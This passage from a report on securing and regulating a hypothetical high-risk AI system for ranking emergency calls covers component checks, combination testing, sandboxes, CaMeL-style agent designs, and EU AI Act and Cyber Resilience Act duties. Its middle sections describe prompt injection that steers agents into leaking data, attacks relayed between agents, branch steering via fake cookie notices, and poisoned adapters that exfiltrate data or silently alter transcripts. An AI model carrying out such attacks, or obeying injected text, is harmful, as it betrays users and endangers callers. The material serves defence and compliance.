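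File formats cause similar gaps. In the 2025 paper *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, PickleScan detected none of the test attacks because it classified every file as "not a pickle". Hugging Face displays the most severe result from several scanners, so another scanner can still flag a file that PickleScan misses. Before trusting a clean result, the provider should test its scanner on known malicious files in each format the system accepts.

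### Testing combinations

Components that work separately can fail when combined. If the invented system has 20 optional components, each on or off, it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Testing them all at one minute each would take about two years.

Eight tests are enough to cover every on/off combination for every pair among 20 components. In the first test, all components are off. In the other seven, each component is on in exactly four tests, and no two components are on in the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is enough for 20 components.

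This covers all four on/off settings of any pair of components. Both are off in the first test. Both are on in at least one test, because two groups of four tests chosen from seven must overlap. Each is also on at least once while the other is off, because the two groups are different but equally large.

The eight tests can still miss a fault that depends on three components. Suppose one component is on in tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, another in tests 2, 6, 7 and 8, and a third in tests 3, 4, 6 and 7. Each pair is on together in at least one test, but no test has all three on. Forty well-chosen tests can cover every on/off combination of every group of three components, although they can miss faults that depend on four.

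Each test here covers one configuration of the system and can involve many calls. To show a miss rate below 1% in each of the eight configurations, the provider needs at least 299 urgent calls per configuration, or 2,392 in total. Checking only that the system starts and produces a ranking takes far fewer calls.

Allowing fewer combinations is often better. Suppose 15 of the 20 components are language adapters and only one adapter can be active during a call. That leaves 15 × 2⁵ = 480 combinations. Thirty tests can cover every permitted pair if each adapter runs twice, with opposite settings for the other five components. Those settings have to vary between adapters so that the tests also cover every pair among the five. The plan with eight tests would not work because it would activate several adapters at once. The allowlist should therefore specify permitted combinations as well as permitted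 components.

### Sandboxes and network limits

The NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features and denying it access to any files or networks it does not need. In the invented system, the transcription process needs to read the audio and the adapter and write a transcript, but has no need for access to the dispatchers' queue, stored passwords or the internet.

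If a component needs the internet, a filtering proxy can limit it to listed addresses. Limiting only the type of connection is not enough, because the fake LoRA adapter sent its data over an encrypted web connection, which most networks allow. In a sandbox without outside connections, it could still have collected the data but not sent it anywhere.

Credentials need limits too. The NSA describes MCP tools for GitHub that received access to all of a user's private and public repositories. With that access, a malicious tool could read a private file and publish it. Limiting access to a single repository would have prevented this.

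A sandbox does not prevent misuse of permitted access. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how an injected instruction can make an agent with permission to send email include confidential data in a plausible message. Similarly, a poisoned adapter can leave the word "unconscious" out of a transcript without network access.

### Agent designs that limit what untrusted data can do

Some agent designs keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

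1. A privileged language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. Ordinary software carries out the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan requires reading untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts the necessary information. This model has no access to tools.
4. The software stores the result without showing it to the privileged model, and records where it came from and who may read it.
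5. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against security policies.

In the invented system, the plan might be to extract the location from the transcript, send it to the map tool and show the coordinates to the dispatcher. A caller who dictates an instruction to message a hospital cannot add a step to the plan, but the instruction can change the extracted location, and the caller can still give a false one.

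Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the design without additional security policies on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL with its policy checks on simulated banking tasks and compared it with an agent built on a method whose security properties they had proved. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules. The stricter set came from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), whose method also labels data and checks the labels before an agent acts.

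| Study | Protection | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | CaMeL in each agent | 0.2%, down from 12.9% | 21.6 percentage points fewer |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Version for several agents | None | A further 3.2 points fewer |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL with policy checks | None in the completed runs | 37.5%, about half the rate without checks |
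| Garby and colleagues | Agent built on the proved method | 2 of 1,296 runs | About twice the rate of CaMeL with checks |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Rules on the origin of data | – | 62.5% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Stricter information-flow rules | – | 33.2% |

The last two figures compare with 83.7% for a simpler defence that limits the agent to tools chosen based on the user's request. In the first two rows, attacks and lost tasks were measured on different benchmarks.

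The agents completed fewer tasks for two reasons. First, the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. If the map tool returns two villages with the same name, the agent can run another search only if its plan allowed for this. Better models handle this better, and the two strongest that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested lost 13.4 percentage points instead of 21.6. Second, strict policies can make a task impossible, even for a better model.

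The attack figures also need careful reading, because any design that plans first would easily stop many of the attacks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the plan would normally never include the action the attacker needed. In both attacks that succeeded against their own agent, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there. The agent did so, but the attacker had changed the file.

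Protecting each agent separately can leave a gap between them. One agent may copy untrusted text into its instruction to a second agent, which then treats that text as a request from its user. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, all the attacks that still succeeded against agents with CaMeL worked this way. Their multi-agent version of CaMeL closes the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

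Data can also influence which part of an existing plan an agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and gives the example of an agent that clicks on a malicious advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The invented provider could use it to reject any plan to message a hospital without a dispatcher's approval. Data could still steer the agent towards a harmful action that the policy permits, and the check can reject some safe plans.

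### Logs and earlier versions

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the output. For each component it loads, the invented system should also record the version, the hash, the result of the signature check and which emergency calls used the component. If an adapter later proves faulty, the emergency centre can then find the affected callers. The system should also log refused loads, since repeated refusals may be the first sign of an attack. Components must not be able to change the log, because malware could then delete its traces.

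The last good version should be stored on the emergency centre's own computers, because the provider's server may be unavailable or under attack. The system also has to restore that version's settings, such as its calibrated confidence thresholds. If a remote service no longer offers its earlier version, the only safe option may be to switch the tool off.

### A new language adapter in the invented system

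Suppose the provider has retrained the invented system's Ukrainian adapter and wants version 2 to replace version 1. It follows the procedure before any emergency centre receives the file:

1. It decides that the correction cannot wait for the next release, but lets the system download adapters only outside calls.
2. It adds version 2 to the inventory, with its training recordings and the version of the speech recogniser it needs.
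3. It tests the adapter on at least 299 urgent Ukrainian calls for each of three kinds of background noise, or 897 in total. It recalibrates the confidence thresholds on other calls and repeats the two combination tests that include this adapter.
4. It approves the exact file for use with that recogniser, records its hash and signs it.
5. It releases the adapter to one emergency centre first, where the adapter runs in a sandbox without outside connections.

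On a Saturday night, another centre downloads version 2 and the signature check fails. The file may be damaged, somebody may have altered it, or the centre may have the wrong public key. The system refuses the file whatever the cause. It keeps version 1 active until version 2 has passed every check, so callers notice nothing. The system also logs the failure and alerts the provider, and dispatchers cannot override the refusal.

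If version 2 is already in use and fails the check when a server restarts, the system tries version 1, provided that it is still on the approved list, works with the current recogniser and passes its own checks. Until an adapter is ready, the system marks Ukrainian calls as unranked within five seconds. If 6 of 300 calls an hour are in Ukrainian, the four operators can easily rank them by hand.

If version 1 fails as well, Ukrainian calls remain unranked. If every adapter fails, the cause is probably something they share, such as the public key. All 300 calls an hour would then be unranked, far more than the operators could handle, so the centre should remove the ranking and take calls in order of arrival.

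The provider can start by comparing the adapter file's hash with the one it recorded at release, using a copy of the record kept outside the affected centre. If the hashes match, the adapter is intact and the fault lies in the signature, the key or the checking software. If they differ, the provider should keep the file as evidence and treat the centre's download route as compromised until it finds an innocent explanation.

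## Keeping the evidence valid after release

When the provider of the invented emergency-call system replaces version 1 of its Ukrainian adapter with version 2, the emergency centres start using a combination of files that did not exist at release. In the AI Act's conformity assessment, a provider demonstrates that its system, as it stands at that moment, meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Only some later changes require a new assessment.

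The invented provider has to judge this alone. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III do not need a notified body (an independent organisation that checks products), and emergency calls come under point 5. If an authority disagrees with the provider's judgement, the changed system might already have ranked thousands of calls by then.

### When a change is substantial

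Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the current deployer continues to use the system. The amendments of July 2026 did not change either provision.

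The new assessment can reuse old evidence. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" on EU product rules, which does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. For AI, showing that an aspect is unaffected may take many tests, because a new speech recogniser can alter the rank of any call.

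It is unclear how far a provider can avoid new assessments by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes only for systems that continue to learn after release. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The invented system does not do this, because its provider trains each adapter and then releases it.

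The provider would have to rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes for every type of system. Annex IV, on technical documentation, supports this wider reading because it requires a description of planned changes "where applicable" and does not limit this to learning systems. CERRE also assumes that a change plan can cover an ordinary update that a provider releases. One could object that the wider reading would make the exemption for learning systems redundant. It still seems the stronger reading, but no court has confirmed it.

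Recital 128 is stricter than the article because it calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. A recital cannot create a duty, but a provider that changes the operating system should record why compliance is unaffected.

A planned change can still cause problems elsewhere. In an example from CERRE, one hospital system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update to the first system stays within its approved plan but may still make the ward alarms less reliable. Similarly, a new adapter could alter the transcripts that the invented ranking model depends on, so the provider has to test the whole chain.

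In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE doesn't want routine updates to count as substantial modifications, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the project, would benefit from that reading. As a safeguard, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

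### Defining an approved range of adapters

A plan that merely allowed "improved adapters" would leave an assessor nothing to check. For the invented system, the provider could specify:

- what may change, such as the weights of adapters for ten named languages, in the safetensors format and for one version of the speech recogniser;
- what has to stay the same, including the ranking model, the map tool and the fallback;
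- the tests and limits for each language, including the limits on missed urgent calls, false alarms and unranked calls;
- how far a new adapter's results may differ from those in the original assessment;
- who approves a release, and what happens if an adapter fails.

The comparison with the original assessment matters because small losses add up. If each version is allowed to miss 0.1 percentage points more urgent calls than the one before, a system that starts by missing 0.4% could be missing 1.2% after eight updates. The 1% limit should prevent this, but a test of a few hundred calls cannot reliably distinguish 0.9% from 1.1%.

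A wider range reduces the number of later assessments, but the provider has to produce evidence for the whole range at the start.

### Three changes to the invented system

| Change | Substantial modification? | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves the results unchanged | No | Fairly certain |
| New language adapter within the approved range | Probably not | Depends on the wider reading of planned changes |
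| New language adapter outside the approved range | Probably | Uncertain |
| New speech recogniser or ranking model | Yes, unless the initial assessment covered it | Uncertain how far a plan can cover a new model |

The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Before installing a patch for the software that loads adapters, the provider should replay a fixed set of calls and compare the ranks and response times. If they differ, the provider can no longer assume that the patch is maintenance.

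An adapter for a new language may change the system's intended purpose, because the AI Act defines that purpose to include the conditions of use in the provider's instructions, which list the supported languages. The provider could argue that the purpose is still to rank emergency calls. CERRE considers it unclear when an extension within a single Annex III use becomes substantial, so a new assessment is the safer choice.

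CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system. How the change is treated depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A plan to accept any model that passes the existing tests would be hard to defend, because the provider designed those tests around the old model's weaknesses.

The emergency centre can also make a substantial modification. If it connects the weather tool from the earlier example without the original provider's agreement, it may become the provider of the modified system and take on all of a provider's duties. CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require the centre to notify the original provider of such a change. The contract should therefore require notice, and the system should block unapproved tools.

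Under Recital 177 of the Act, the "significant change" in design that ends the exemption for older systems is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Planning changes in advance is less help for an older system that never had an initial conformity assessment, because there was no assessment in which to include them.

### Which rules reach a run-time component

Article 15(5) mentions attacks on "pre-trained components used in training". That phrase covers the speech recogniser on which the hypothetical provider trains its adapters, but not a map tool that the system loads after release. As with prompt injection, the omission has little legal effect, because the general duty in Article 15(5) still applies. If the tool fails by accident, Article 15(4) applies, since it expressly covers faults arising from interaction with other systems.

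The gap in the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 matters more, because CEN and CENELEC exclude conventional cybersecurity from its scope. A provider may therefore need different rules for different problems with the same tool:

| Problem with the map tool | AI Act | prEN 18282 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| It swaps latitude and longitude by mistake | Article 15(4) | Not covered | Generally not covered |
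| Its description contains hidden instructions for the model | Article 15(5) | Covered | Probably covered |
| Its installation package contains malware | Article 15(5) | Not covered | Covered |

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. The CRA would cover the invented system if the emergency centres installed it on their own computers, but might not if they only used it as an online service.

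Manufacturers have to keep a software bill of materials that lists at least the product's top-level dependencies, the components it uses directly. That minimum is too low for the invented provider, because such a list would leave out a package like LiteLLM if another package had installed it.

Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, provide security updates separately from new functions. This separation helps under the AI Act, because a security patch alone is less likely to be a substantial modification than one bundled with a new model.

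The CRA defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. The Commission's July 2026 guidance explains the CRA definition and includes 67 practical examples on this and other subjects. According to CERRE, assessing an update under an earlier draft involved checking whether it creates new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. These checks are also useful for an AI system, but they do not show whether its accuracy has fallen.

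In July 2026, the European Union added Article 42(3) to the AI Act. Under it, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the CRA counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. According to the recitals, this applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's CRA declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The hypothetical provider therefore cannot rely on a declaration that covers passwords and software updates but omits data poisoning. Even a complete declaration is not evidence of accuracy or robustness to accidents.

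### What suppliers owe the provider

The written agreement with suppliers under Article 25(4) is compulsory, but the Act does not specify how much notice a supplier must give before it changes a component. For the map tool, the agreement should require:

- notice of changes, with time for the provider to test them;
- access to a test copy of each new version;
- a version number and hash for every file;
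- a description of known failures;
- a contact who can respond during an incident.

If the supplier refuses, the provider should choose another tool or run a fixed copy itself.

Article 25(2) releases the original provider of an AI system from its duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) contains no such exception, and CERRE finds it unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk use must still help when its system becomes a component of a high-risk one. The July amendments kept this difference.

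The CRA partly fills the gap left by the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) by requiring manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including open-source ones. It also places some duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations that support the development of open-source software for commercial use. However, a volunteer who publishes an adapter still does not have to explain how it performs on Ukrainian emergency calls.

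### The file an assessor should see

Annex IV sets out what the technical documentation must contain. The July amendments left the annex unchanged but extended the option of a simplified form from small and medium-sized companies to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. The Commission must provide the form.

| Subject in Annex IV | Evidence for the invented system |
|---|---|
| The system and its versions | Inventory of components with versions and hashes |
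| Tools and models from third parties | Supplier agreements and the origin of open-source files |
| Planned changes | The approved range of adapters |
| Testing | Dated and signed reports, including failed tests |
| Performance measures | Reasons for the 1% limit, and results for each language |
| Cybersecurity | Attack tests, with the attackers' knowledge and budget |
| Changes after release | Each change, and why it was or was not substantial |
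| Monitoring | The post-market monitoring plan |

An assessor can check whether these documents are consistent by tracing one recent emergency call, chosen at random. The logs should show which recogniser, adapter and map tool handled the call, and the file should contain a test report for that combination. If it doesn't, the system has been running in a form the provider has no evidence for.

The provider has to keep the documentation for ten years after it places the system on the market. It should also keep superseded versions, because an investigation may concern a call made several years earlier.

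### Logs and post-market monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. One purpose of these records is to identify situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification, so they should include every component the system loads.

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months may be too short if a faulty adapter is discovered after nine. But the logs of emergency calls contain health data, which the provider should not keep longer than necessary. The provider can store the component version history separately from what callers said and keep that history longer.

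Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. It will need some of this data from deployers, but it does not have to collect sensitive operational data from law-enforcement authorities. This exemption could limit monitoring in a centre run by the police. The original Act let the Commission impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. The July amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

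The hypothetical provider could have experienced dispatchers review 300 urgent calls a month and investigate whenever the system missed five or more of them. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 2%, the check would detect the increase in about 72% of months.

To find those 300 calls, the dispatchers would have to listen to about 6,000 random calls, including many that the system ranked low. The provider could find some dangerous errors quickly, and with less work, by checking low-ranked calls after which ambulance crews found a patient in a critical condition. These checks could not replace the random sample, because the crews' records would not show every urgent call that the system missed.

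### Feedback loops in systems that keep learning

Suppose a different version of the invented system retrains itself every night on the urgency that dispatchers record for each call. Of 100 urgent calls in one dialect, it ranks 10 too low. The dispatchers correct four of these errors but accept the low rank for the other six. That night, the system trains on six urgent calls labelled as non-urgent, which can make it more likely to miss similar calls in future.

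The errors also distort the monitoring. The records show 94 urgent calls, of which the system missed four, so the apparent miss rate is 4.3% instead of 10%. If dispatchers trust the system more and correct fewer errors, the apparent rate may fall while the true rate rises.

To break the feedback loop, the provider can have experienced dispatchers label a random sample of recordings without seeing the system's rank or the original dispatcher's decision. It should reserve some of these calls for testing and stop the system's learning if the results fall outside the approved limits. Planning the changes in advance may avoid a new conformity assessment, but the provider must still control the loop.

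The same problem can arise if a provider retrains a model by hand every three months on dispatchers' records. The rule on feedback loops does not cover this case, but the general duty of resilience does, so the provider should use independent labels there too.

### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights, even if the system caused them only indirectly. A caller's death after the system ranked the call too low could qualify, even though a dispatcher decided whom to help first. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the CRA's reporting deadlines.

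| Event | Law | Latest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Death | AI Act | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Act | 2 days |
| Most other serious incidents | AI Act | 15 days |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | CRA | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix |
| Severe security incident | CRA | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report one month after that |

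The AI Act's deadlines for reporting an incident run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link between the AI system and the incident.

If an attacker replaced the Ukrainian adapter and a caller died because the system loaded it, the provider would have to report under both laws. A single submission to ENISA's reporting platform reaches ENISA and the national cybersecurity teams, but the provider still has to report the death under the AI Act. If the adapter was faulty because of poor training data and there was no attack, the provider would normally need to file only the AI Act report.

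The provider can switch back to version 1 to protect other callers, but it should first preserve an exact copy of version 2, its settings and its logs. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The July amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act, so both have formally applied since August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. The most plausible reading is that providers of stand-alone systems must comply with both articles from December 2027. The CRA's reporting duties already apply to manufacturers of the products it covers.
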